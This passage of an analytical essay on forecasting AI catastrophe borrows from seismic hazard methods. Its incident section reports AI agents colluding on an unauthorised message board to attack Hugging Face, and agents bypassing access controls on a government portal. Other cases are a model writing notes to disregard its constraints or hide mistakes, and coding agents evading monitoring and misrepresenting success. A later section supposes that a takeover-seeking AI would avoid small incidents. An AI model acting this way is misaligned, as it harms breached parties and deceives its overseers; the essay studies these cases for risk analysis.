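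The steps in a pathway may also fail together. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail 1% of the time. If the same flaw causes every failure, both fail 10% of the time. Many risk models assume that such failures are unrelated. Jackson and colleagues say this is "rarely justified", because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is usually good at others. Measuring all the connections quickly becomes impractical, since five quantities have 10 pairs that might be related and ten quantities have 45.

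One partial solution is to ask specialists for the chance of each step given that the previous one has succeeded, as in the cyber models. They then have to picture an attacker who has already got that far. An AI system that has escaped its developer's control might be able to defeat the next safeguard with the same abilities, so the 0.1 in the example could be close to 1. Earthquakes can surprise forecasters in a similar way, as when five regions off Tohoku broke together. But unlike an earthquake, a capable AI system or a human attacker may search for the weakest safeguard.

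People also react to forecasts. If a government reads that the ten-year risk is 12.2% and makes developers fix the useless safeguards, the risk falls, and a decade without a catastrophe would not show that the forecast was wrong. The cyber models leave out most such reactions, including new defences, and assume that attackers can get around the safeguards on AI models. Murray and colleagues justify leaving out these reactions by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. This is plausible over a short period but less so over several years.

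Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving separate probabilities for different courses of action, such as development at full speed and development with mandatory safety tests. A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why this is harder for AI than for climate change. Climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI companies will always try to make their systems do what users want, because customers won't pay for systems that don't, so there is no natural forecast "without safety work". A forecaster can still choose a reference case, but has to describe it in detail. Only one course of action will happen, so nobody can ever directly check the forecasts for the others.

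### Do the numbers have any basis?

Better record-keeping would not satisfy Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that essay. They reject the proposed reference classes and argue that forecasters have no theory to calculate from either. Some researchers have tried to calculate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions weak, and point out that even a correct date would not give the chance of losing control. Forecasters are left with judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

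They object to using these numbers in public policy because a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine. A forecaster's belief that the probability is 10% is not such a reason. They accept that companies may find the numbers helpful, and they support forecasts of more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs.

Defenders of the forecasts reply that officials have to act on some view of the risk, whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a vaguer kind of forecast. Governments plan for nuclear escalation with almost no past cases to learn from, and estimating how one event would change the odds of another helps them decide what to monitor.

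Putting estimates in numbers also makes contradictions easier to find, though a forecaster whose estimates are consistent can still be badly wrong. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the power grid for a day. If the sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance, the figures are inconsistent, because that scenario alone contributes a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, ten times the sceptic's total.

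The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit freedom. Yet they also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Another reader fairly objected that they can't be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. The burden-of-proof argument can support waiting for better evidence, but it can't show that restrictions would increase the risk.

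Whether the numbers have any basis depends on the pathway. Police and security companies have records of ransomware attacks, and researchers can measure whether AI helps people carry them out, so an estimate for that pathway has some evidence behind it. For loss of control, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is no baseline risk without AI to start from. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies almost fully to that pathway. Multiplying a guess by well-measured numbers still gives a guess, and a long formula can make the result look better founded than it is.

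Writing out the sum is still useful for deciding what to investigate. In the invented example, doubling the rate of attacks on infrastructure would raise the ten-year probability from 3.9% to 5.8%. Finding that nothing stops an escaped AI system would raise it to 12.2%, so testing the safeguards meant to stop one would be a better use of money than counting attacks more precisely.

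## Do small AI incidents reveal the rate of large ones?

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have a growing number of small incidents to count but no large ones. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into a company's servers and an Australian government portal, but caused nothing close to a catastrophe. Seismologists use the Gutenberg–Richter relation to estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the rate of small ones. If AI incidents followed a similar rule, forecasters could rely much less on judgment.

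### The asteroid case

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept extrapolating from small asteroid impacts to large ones. The key step, they say, is relating an impact's energy to how often impacts of that energy happen. Astronomers can also estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe, then use that relationship to estimate how often such an impact would happen.

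Physics supports extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones. Both obey the same laws of motion, and at the same density and speed, an asteroid ten times as wide carries a thousand times as much energy. Human activity also doesn't change how many asteroids there are.

Even for asteroids, only the hazard estimate rests on good data. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that nobody can reliably estimate whether people could deflect a large asteroid. With AI, human responses affect the hazard as well.

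### A thousandfold extrapolation

The simplest equivalent for AI would be a power law:

N(x) = N(x₀) × (x / x₀)^(−α)

N(x) is the number of incidents a year that cause losses above x, and x₀ is a smaller loss for which the forecaster has a good count of incidents. The exponent α sets how quickly incidents become rarer as losses grow. This is the Gutenberg–Richter relation with the logarithm of the loss in place of magnitude, and α corresponds to b.

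Suppose, for illustration, that 100 AI incidents a year cause losses above $1 million. A forecaster wants to estimate how many a year cause losses above $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's SB 53.

| Exponent | Above $10 million, per year | Above $100 million, per year | Above $1 billion, per year | Chance of at least one above $1 billion in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | 4 | 0.79 | Over 99.9% |
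| 1.0 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 63% |
| 1.3 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.013 | 12% |

The highest rate is four times the lowest for incidents above $10 million and 63 times the lowest for incidents above $1 billion. A forecaster with one year of data would mostly be trying to distinguish 20 incidents above $10 million from ten or five.

Even perfect records would leave the rate of large incidents very uncertain. If the true exponent is 1.0, a sample of 100 incidents would give it only to within about 0.2 either way at the usual level of confidence. The rate above $1 billion could then be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.4 a year, a 16-fold range. Narrowing that to twofold would take about 1,500 incidents, or 15 years of data at 100 incidents a year, and AI systems will change in that time.

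The exponent also determines whether large or small incidents cause most of the losses. At 0.7, incidents in each tenfold size range cause about twice the total losses of those in the range below, so rare disasters cause most of the losses. At 1.3, each range causes half the losses of the one below, so most losses come from frequent small incidents.

All this assumes that the power law continues beyond the data. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a power law. Extending that power law to the death of everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure very seriously. The trend held over a thousandfold range of deaths, and the extrapolation extends it by a further factor of about ten million.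 If the trend curved slightly downward, the result would be at least a thousand times smaller. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and a difference that large changes even a thousandfold extrapolation by a factor of about 30,000.

titotal thinks a similar analysis of deaths caused by AI would be useless, because there have been too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

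### Counting the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

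This attack could count as one incident or 700. The agents gave one another tasks and shared methods, so their decisions were far from independent. Seismologists often remove aftershocks before estimating the long-term rate of earthquakes, and by the same logic the attack is one incident. But a forecaster who counts it this way needs a measure of its size. Otherwise, it will look no larger than a single agent misusing a password.

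OpenAI's public list of incidents raises the same difficulty. It had 19 entries by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), but some entries cover many events. In one, a model in training left itself notes 27 times telling it to disregard its normal constraints (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Another entry covers notes about hiding mistakes, and OpenAI said only that this had happened "many" times.

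The severity labels don't measure harm either. OpenAI marked two of the four cases it added in October as "critical". In one of them, an agent bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "critical" incident can therefore cause far less than "severe" harm. The label may better reflect how badly the system behaved, which could predict future danger better than the damage does, but it doesn't give the forecaster a value of x.

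OpenAI did not name the government website, so anyone compiling incidents from public reports would have to check whether this was the same event as the breach of an Australian Medicare data portal, also in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but warned that in other areas the effects might be more serious. Measured in deaths or dollars, incidents like these would probably fall below the $1 million where the invented example starts.

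### What the records miss

Many incidents come to light late. The four cases OpenAI added in October all happened in June, and Forlini reports that the company did not know about three of them until August or September. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach in September. A July count of June's incidents would have been much too low, and an apparent fall in recent months may only mean that nobody has found the latest incidents yet.

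Companies also choose what to publish. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI then introduced a voluntary disclosure policy. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the first six cases as "unexpected or concerning model behavior", so the company selected them partly because they were informative, not at random. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to disclose less.

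Legal duties to report would help only partly. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that a European code gives AI companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to officials, not the public. The wiki posts fit none of the categories cleanly, because the categories don't cover misbehaviour without a breach or measurable harm, and forecasters need data on those small incidents to extrapolate to large ones.

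Databases such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker collect cases from many companies. Specialists at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that developers publicise successes more than failures. They also said that records often show that an incident occurred but not what the AI system contributed. For example, public lists of software vulnerabilities generally don't record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources. As criminals start using AI routinely, researchers will lose the cases without AI that they need for comparison.

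Missing small incidents can make large ones look more common than they are. Suppose the true exponent is 1.0 and the records include every incident above $10 million but only half of those between $1 million and $10 million. A forecaster would then count 55 incidents a year above $1 million instead of 100, but still count all ten above $10 million. The exponent would appear to be 0.74, and the estimated rate above $1 billion would be 0.33 a year, more than three times the true rate. If companies hid their largest incidents instead, large incidents would look rarer than they are. Seismologists reduce this problem by counting only earthquakes above the size at which their instruments detect nearly all of them, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI incidents.

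### Incidents per agent-hour

Even a complete count of incidents would have to be divided by the hours agents worked to give a rate. If incidents doubled in a year while agents worked five times as many hours, the rate per agent-hour would have fallen by 60%. Forecasting next year's incidents requires both that rate and the number of hours agents are likely to work.

The agent-hours being counted must also carry similar risk. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in the July test, or between 1% and 4%, attacked Hugging Face. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that over 90% joined in. Neither percentage applies to an ordinary coding assistant. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be hacked in the way the instructions require, and it was usually agents with impossible tasks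 that began looking for ways to cheat. A useful record would therefore separate agent-hours by type of task, internet access and safeguards, much as seismologists estimate a rate for each fault.

Some incident rates for coding agents have a known denominator. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2%. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI checked tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and had about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. None of the real conversations triggered the highest level. The moderate alert rate was at most one in 10,000 runs, about 200 times lower than either 2% figure. Differences between the agents and their work may explain part of the gap, but the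 two projects also used different definitions and detectors. Researchers would need to apply one definition to both sets of runs to tell how much of the gap is real.

The methods for detecting incidents also change. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all its evaluation runs and all its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from scores on their work. It also cut off access to the live internet during training and evaluation. Better monitoring should raise the number of incidents recorded, and less internet access should lower the number that happen, so we can't tell from the total alone how much each change contributed.

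METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would be a good start, but the logs would also need to include the agent-hours in which nothing went wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet implemented AI incident reporting on a wide scale.

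### Precursors or a different mechanism

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that small incidents and large ones have the same causes. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, argued that OpenAI's automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which made cheating more likely the next time. If so, the same training could produce worse behaviour in more capable systems. Some seismologists think a large earthquake is a small slip that happens to keep going, and the July attack grew in the same way. It began when one agent with an impossible task asked for help on the message board. Three days later, roughly 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day.

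On this view, each small incident has some chance of growing into a large one, so a forecaster can use the number of small incidents to estimate the rate of large ones. This doesn't mean that any particular incident is a warning, any more than a particular small earthquake is.

A takeover might instead happen through a different mechanism from small incidents. The agents in July were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored, and METR's investigation did not cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. A system that wanted lasting control, and was capable enough to plan for it, would have a reason to avoid small incidents that might alert people, so a low number of them would be only weak evidence that a takeover is unlikely.

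Some faults may depart from the Gutenberg–Richter relation in a similar way. Suppose a fault has one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more each year. With the usual tenfold drop for each step in magnitude, it should have one of magnitude 7 or more every 1,000 years. If geologists dig trenches across the fault and find that earthquakes that large happened every 200 years, the extrapolated rate was too low by a factor of five. Geologists can discover this error because past earthquakes left traces in the ground, but there are no past AI takeovers to check a forecast against.

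The power law could also overestimate the number of catastrophes. People respond more strongly to large incidents than to small ones, and may contain most of the large ones before they become catastrophes.

Extrapolating from small incidents is most promising for cyberattacks and accidents with losses up to about $1 billion. Incidents with losses of $10 million and $100 million should appear first, and counting them would show whether the trend is holding. An AI takeover is a loss of control, which has no clear place on a scale of financial losses, so even an accurate curve of those losses would not give its probability.

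A forecaster who doesn't know whether small AI incidents are precursors of catastrophe or whether catastrophe has a separate mechanism can still learn from the number of incidents. Suppose the forecaster thinks the two views equally likely and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year under each. The chance changes in proportion to the number of small incidents under the first view and stays at 1% under the second. A tenfold fall in incidents would then lower the average of the two estimates only to 0.55%, but a tenfold rise would increase it to 5.5%.

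## How should disagreement between experts and models be stated?

A forecaster undecided between a 1% and a 10% yearly chance of AI catastrophe can report the average, 5.5%, but readers can't tell from that number how far apart the two estimates are. Seismologists have the same problem when their models disagree, and have argued for decades about how much of the disagreement to show.

### Logic trees

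Hazard analysts set out their disagreements in a logic tree. Each fork is a question the evidence leaves open, such as how large an earthquake a fault can produce. Each branch is a possible answer with a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to 1.

Suppose analysts give a weight of 0.6 to a maximum magnitude of 7.0 and 0.4 to a maximum of 7.5. They also give a weight of 0.7 to one model of shaking and 0.3 to another that predicts stronger shaking. The combination of the larger maximum and the stronger shaking has a weight of 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. The analysts run the whole hazard calculation once for each of the four combinations and get four weighted hazard curves.

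A weight expresses how strongly the analysts believe that a branch is right. Aleatory variability, such as the scatter in shaking from one earthquake to the next, stays inside each calculation.

### The SSHAC procedure

Someone has to choose the branches and weights. Earlier American hazard studies had reached very different results even though competent specialists had worked from much the same data. In the 1990s two government agencies and the power industry's research institute asked the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out how to do better. *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, by committee members Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), concluded that the differences commonly came from how analysts had collected and combined expert opinions, not from the science. Some studies had confused the experts' roles, so that the same people defended their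 own theories and judged everyone else's.

SSHAC's procedure gives experts separate roles, which 2018 guidance from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes in detail. Proponents defend a particular model. Resource experts explain a dataset without arguing for any interpretation. Evaluators question both groups and then build the logic tree, and they must be as critical of their own published models as of anyone else's. A peer review panel follows the work throughout. Its members must be satisfied that the evaluators considered all the relevant evidence and justified their weights, but they don't have to agree with the tree.

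The more demanding versions include three workshops. Specialists present the data at the first, proponents debate their models at the second, and the evaluators defend a draft of the tree at the third. Organisers can also hide the absolute level of hazard in early results and show only how much each choice raises or lowers it, because evaluators might otherwise steer towards a previous study's figure or a level the plant's design could already withstand.

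Experts may never agree on the value of a parameter, but they may still agree that a certain range of values, with certain weights, fairly represents what informed specialists believe. Budnitz and colleagues thought this was potentially the easiest kind of consensus to reach, and that it solved the problem of how much weight to give a lone dissenter. In one past study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a fifth of the total weight. But if the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would support it, a weight of 1% represents the field better.

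The NRC requires evaluators to leave out any view they consider indefensible and explain why, instead of giving it a tiny weight to look thorough. This keeps absurd views from distorting the result, but evaluators could also exclude a view that later turns out to be right. Before the magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku in 2011, many Japanese specialists would have opposed including one that large there.

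The NRC acknowledges that no calculation can show that a tree covers all the defensible views. The review panel can only confirm that the evaluators followed the procedure. In the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, a panel of the US National Research Council praised the separation of roles but wasn't sure that experts can judge what their whole field believes.

### PEGASOS

Switzerland's nuclear operators paid for PEGASOS, one of the largest studies of this kind. It ran from 2000 to 2004 and used the most elaborate version of the SSHAC procedure to estimate the earthquake hazard at four nuclear plant sites. Jens-Uwe Klügel, a risk analyst at the Gösgen plant, criticized the results before the full report was public. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method* (2005), he argued that the procedure can greatly overestimate the hazard in regions with little seismic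 activity because nothing limits how much uncertainty accumulates. He also said that the preliminary results had failed all his geological and scientific checks.

His argument about accumulating uncertainty has some mathematical basis. Suppose evaluators start with a single estimate of one in 10,000 a year, then admit they know very little and replace it with two equally likely values, one ten times lower and one ten times higher. The mean rises to about five in 10,000, although they have found no new evidence of danger. One expert's doubts raised the average hazard at Yucca Mountain in much the same way.

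Ten seismologists and engineers, including Kevin Coppersmith, who had been a member of SSHAC, replied to Klügel in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (Musson, Toro and colleagues, 2005). They said that he had misunderstood the role of uncertainty and that his checks were not validation, only separate hazard calculations with different and often questionable assumptions. If so, his different answers couldn't show which calculation was wrong.

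Wang (2005), in *Comment on J.U. Klügel's*, accepted the complaints about PEGASOS but blamed probabilistic hazard analysis itself rather than what Klügel had blamed. He argued that the method combines so many possible earthquakes that nobody can say what physical event a point on the hazard curve represents, and that its results therefore shouldn't be compared with historical shaking. That conclusion goes too far, because people can compare a hazard curve with a long enough record even if the curve doesn't correspond to any single earthquake.

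Klügel was right that a wider spread usually raises the mean, but the higher mean is an overestimate only if the experts exaggerated their ignorance. If they really could not tell a rate of one in 100,000 from one in 1,000, the higher mean was the correct response. The operators then paid for better evidence. Renault's *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants* describes a follow-up study that collected more data and used newer models of shaking to reduce the uncertainties. Klügel (2016) reports in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* that the operators' studies continued until 2015 and still followed the SSHAC procedure.

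### Two answers for the Nankai Trough

In 2013, Japan's Earthquake Research Committee, a government body, put the chance of a great Nankai Trough earthquake within 30 years at 60% to 70%. It raised this to 70% to 80% in 2018 and to about 80% in January 2025. On 26 September 2025 it replaced that figure with two ranges, "approximately 60–90% or higher" and "20–50%". Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) reports that the committee had never before listed two probabilities for one earthquake.

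The old figure came from a "time-predictable" model, in which strain builds up at a steady rate and an earthquake strikes when it reaches a limit. A larger earthquake releases more strain, so the wait for the next one is longer. The committee measured the size of each past earthquake by how far the ground had risen at Murotsu, a port in the city of Muroto. It had measurements for only three earthquakes, in 1707, 1854 and 1946. That gave it only two completed waits, of 147 and 92 years, for checking the relationship between uplift and waiting time.

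Researchers then found that the uplift data contained errors the committee's calculation had ignored. Some seismologists also complained that using a special model only for Nankai had inflated its probability relative to other Japanese earthquakes.

The committee answered these criticisms with two new calculations. The one that gives the higher range still uses the uplift at Murotsu, but allows for measurement errors and random variation in how strain builds up. STAR-E Project's *New developments in space-time earthquake forecasting and monitoring* (2025) traces this model to studies from 2002 and 2011, before the committee published its first figure in 2013.

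The lower range comes from the Brownian passage time (BPT) model, which the committee uses for other earthquakes in Japan. This model also assumes that strain builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a limit, so the probability rises over time. But it uses only the dates of past earthquakes, not their sizes, so it needs no uplift data and can use the whole record back to 684. The nine known earthquakes from 684 to 1946 were about 158 years apart on average. A constant rate would give a 17% chance in 30 years, so even the lower range depends partly on the idea that strain has been building up since 1946.

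The committee said it could not decide which model was scientifically better, but it recommended stressing the higher range, on the principle that people should act when in doubt. It also put both ranges in the top category of its three-level danger scale, although that category starts at 26% and the lower range starts slightly below that.

Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called the gap between the ranges "extremely confusing" and asked for a clearer explanation, according to Tokyo Weekender. Tatsuya Ito, the mayor of Tokoname, feared that people would take less care to prepare. Officials in Wakayama worried about how residents would react, and officials in Kochi, the prefecture that includes Muroto, expected to focus on the higher figure. The Star's *Japan gov't panel revises chance of megaquake in Nankai Trough*, a report from the Xinhua news agency, gave readers abroad only the higher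 range.

The old 80% was easier to understand only because it left out the committee's choice of model. Each range reflects uncertainty in one model's inputs, while the gap between the ranges shows how much depends on the model. Merging them into "20% to 90% or more", which Science Japan warns against, would hide the distinction between these two sources of uncertainty.

Unlike SSHAC's evaluators, the committee did not weight its models. This does little harm when every model leads to the same decision. For example, a 35% chance of a disaster that could kill 298,000 people justifies evacuation drills as clearly as a 75% chance does. But an insurer setting a premium would need weights, because the higher probability is about twice the lower one.

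### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Estimates of AI extinction differ far more than the two Nankai ranges do. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating risks to humanity and trying to change one another's minds. The organisers offered money for persuading others. Nobody can wait until 2100 to score a forecast, and nobody would be left to score one that human extinction had proved right, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives these results for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

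| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but among the AI experts alone, the 75th percentile is 48 times the 25th. Their median of 3% is therefore a poor summary of their estimates.

The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that were not specific to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that there was little evidence to argue about. It could also mean that each side had evidence but trusted different kinds. Either way, more debate of the same sort would probably not bring the estimates together.

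Disagreement among the tournament's participants wouldn't make it a failure by SSHAC's standards, because SSHAC's procedure doesn't require agreement. The tournament also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, which resembles asking evaluators to represent their whole field. But SSHAC's evaluators give their own judgment and their picture of the field separately, whereas the tournament used predictions about others as an incentive for participants to give their own best estimates.

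An AI version of the SSHAC procedure would also have to settle who belongs to the informed community. Seismologists can roughly agree on who counts as an expert in their field. In AI, the median forecast could differ eightfold depending on whether the organisers chose people who know the technology or people with good forecasting records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people who already believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

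### Averaging three estimates

Suppose a logic tree for AI extinction has three equally weighted branches, at 0.4%, 3% and 20%. The lower two are close to the tournament's medians, and the highest represents a much more worried forecaster. The mean is 7.8%, the median is 3%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers' product) is 2.9%.

| Summary | Original branches | Lowest branch cut to 0.0004% | Highest branch raised to 40% |
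|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.8% | 7.7% | 14.5% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean | 2.9% | 0.29% | 3.6% |

The 20% branch supplies 85% of the mean, so the mean depends largely on the most worried forecaster. The geometric mean is much more sensitive to the least worried one, and would be zero if that forecaster said zero, whatever the other two thought.

The mean is the right summary for someone who has to make a single decision and believes each branch is equally likely to be correct. That person's probability of catastrophe is the average of the branches' probabilities. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion catastrophe. At the mean of 7.8%, the expected loss without the precaution is $7.8 billion, so it is worth buying. Someone who used the median of 3% would put the expected loss at $3 billion and reject the precaution.

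The mean is only as reliable as the weights given to the forecasters. Adding a fourth forecaster who is certain of extinction raises the mean from 7.8% to 26% if that forecaster's weight is 20%, but only to 8.7% if it is 1%. When the weights reflect whom the organisers happened to invite, the mean is not a good basis for a $5 billion decision.

The median is better for describing what a typical forecaster thinks. Extreme answers hardly affect it, which is useful in a survey but a drawback when an extreme answer is right. The geometric mean of the probabilities or odds can suit forecasters who share much of the same information and differ mainly in how they judge it. It is a bad choice when the branches are rival models and only one can be right.

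Some decisions call for a figure well above any average. Marzocchi and Montanari note that designers of nuclear plants usually rely on high percentiles of the models' results, because the consequences of being wrong are so severe. Doing the same with the three branches would mean planning for 20%.

These summaries all omit the value of finding out which branch is right. If the buyer could learn this first, they would buy the $5 billion precaution only on the 20% branch. The expected cost would fall from $5 billion to (0.4 + 3 + 5) / 3, or $2.8 billion, so research that settled the question would be worth up to $2.2 billion. If all three forecasters had said 7.8%, the mean would be the same, but the research would be worth nothing.

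### "Dissolving" AI risk

The choice of average matters even more when forecasters multiply the probabilities of several uncertain steps. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a prize contest entry, argues that people who do this tend to overestimate the danger. For the essay, 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, estimated the probability of each of six steps to catastrophe. The steps were adapted from the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, assuming somebody builds human-level AI.

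The author then treated the spread of answers as uncertainty about each step. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this thousands of times. More than half of the results were below 3%, and the headline estimate, a geometric mean based on odds, was 1.6%.

The results are so low because the product of six probabilities can't exceed the smallest one. If one step has a probability of 1%, the product is at most 1%, however likely the other five are. The essay concludes that the risk is probably low, with a small chance that it is very high. It recommends spending more to find out which, for example by studying whether people could contain an AI system that already had access to significant resources.

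Critics objected to mixing answers from different people. Suppose an optimist gives each of the six steps a 20% chance and a pessimist gives each 90%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. If the computer instead picks each answer at random from the two, all six come from the same person once in 32 tries on average, and the mean falls to 2.8%. Most of the other tries combine optimism about some steps with pessimism about others, a view neither person holds. This mixing would be reasonable if opinions on the steps were unrelated, but someone who thinks AI systems will be hard to align may also think they will be hard to stop.

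The author agreed that this was the most serious weakness, but found only modest correlations in the survey. When each respondent's answers were kept together, the arithmetic mean was about 17% and the geometric mean was 2.3%. Mixing answers from different respondents lowered these to just under 10% and 1.6%. Mixing nearly halved the arithmetic mean, but most of the drop from 17% to 1.6% came from using the geometric mean instead.

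Other critics objected to that choice. The contest's sponsors wanted a probability they could bet on, and someone who thinks several levels of risk are possible should bet on the arithmetic mean, which makes the essay's answer close to 10% instead of 1.6%. The author replied that the distribution was the main point and that no single average should get so much attention. That argument holds up well, but the claim that the community overestimates the risk is much weaker because it depends on preferring the geometric mean. The simulated "worlds" are also only combinations of 42 people's opinions, so the share of them with a low risk is not the probability that the real risk is low.

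### Fitting a distribution to the models

Marzocchi and Montanari recommend reporting a distribution of probabilities instead of a single average. They take every model's probability for the same event, such as shaking above 0.26 g at L'Aquila, and fit a beta distribution to the whole set. This is a smooth curve between 0 and 1 that can take many shapes. Its centre shows the models' overall estimate, and its width shows the epistemic uncertainty. The curve also covers values between and somewhat beyond those the models gave, which is sensible because nobody expects any of the models to be exactly right.

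A beta distribution with the same mean (7.8%) and variance as the three AI branches has parameters of about 0.66 and 7.9. Its median is 4.7%, and it gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between roughly 0.35% and 20%. A forecaster could report this in one sentence, and readers could then use the mean, the median or a high percentile, depending on the decision.

Three estimates are far too few to determine the shape of a distribution, and a different family of distributions could give quite different tails. Marzocchi and Montanari accept that the choice of distribution may be a source of ontological error. But they argue that reporting a single probability requires a much stronger assumption, because it amounts to a distribution with no width. They also prefer independent models, and AI forecasters who read the same arguments and one another's published numbers are not independent.

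A larger difficulty is defining the "true figure". At L'Aquila it is the long-run frequency in an agreed set of observations, and enough data could show that it lies outside the curve. Human extinction can happen only once, so no such frequency exists, and the fitted curve describes only how much the forecasters disagree. For AI-assisted ransomware, testers could prove the whole distribution wrong by grouping many similar companies and counting how many suffer a successful attack each year.

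## What does a record without a catastrophe show?

No AI catastrophe has happened yet. Sceptics take this as a sign that the danger is small, while worried forecasters reply that the dangerous systems don't exist yet. We can calculate how strongly a record without a catastrophe suggests that the danger is small, but the answer depends on how long the record is and whether the danger has been changing.

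### The rule of three

If catastrophes happen at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of T years without one is exp(−λT). By a common convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have given the record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains is found from

exp(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

Under what drug researchers call the rule of three, a side effect seen in none of a trial's n patients could still have a true chance as high as about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.95% for 100 patients, compared with 3% under the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a drug may have side effects that nobody saw in the trial, and that using the limit to assign them a frequency can make them look more common than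 they are.

Both warnings apply to AI. A record that starts with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 has four quiet years. They put an upper limit of 0.75 a year on the rate, which means a 53% chance of catastrophe in any one year. Hardly anyone thinks the chance has been that high. The limit is so loose only because the record is short, and lowering it to 1% a year would take 300 quiet years.

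Natural dangers have a much longer record. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived to set an upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones. They concluded that this chance is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. These limits hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so they don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, such as AI.

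### When the rate changes

Four quiet years limit the sum of the four yearly rates to about 3. Dividing that limit by four gives a limit on each year's rate only if the rate is constant.

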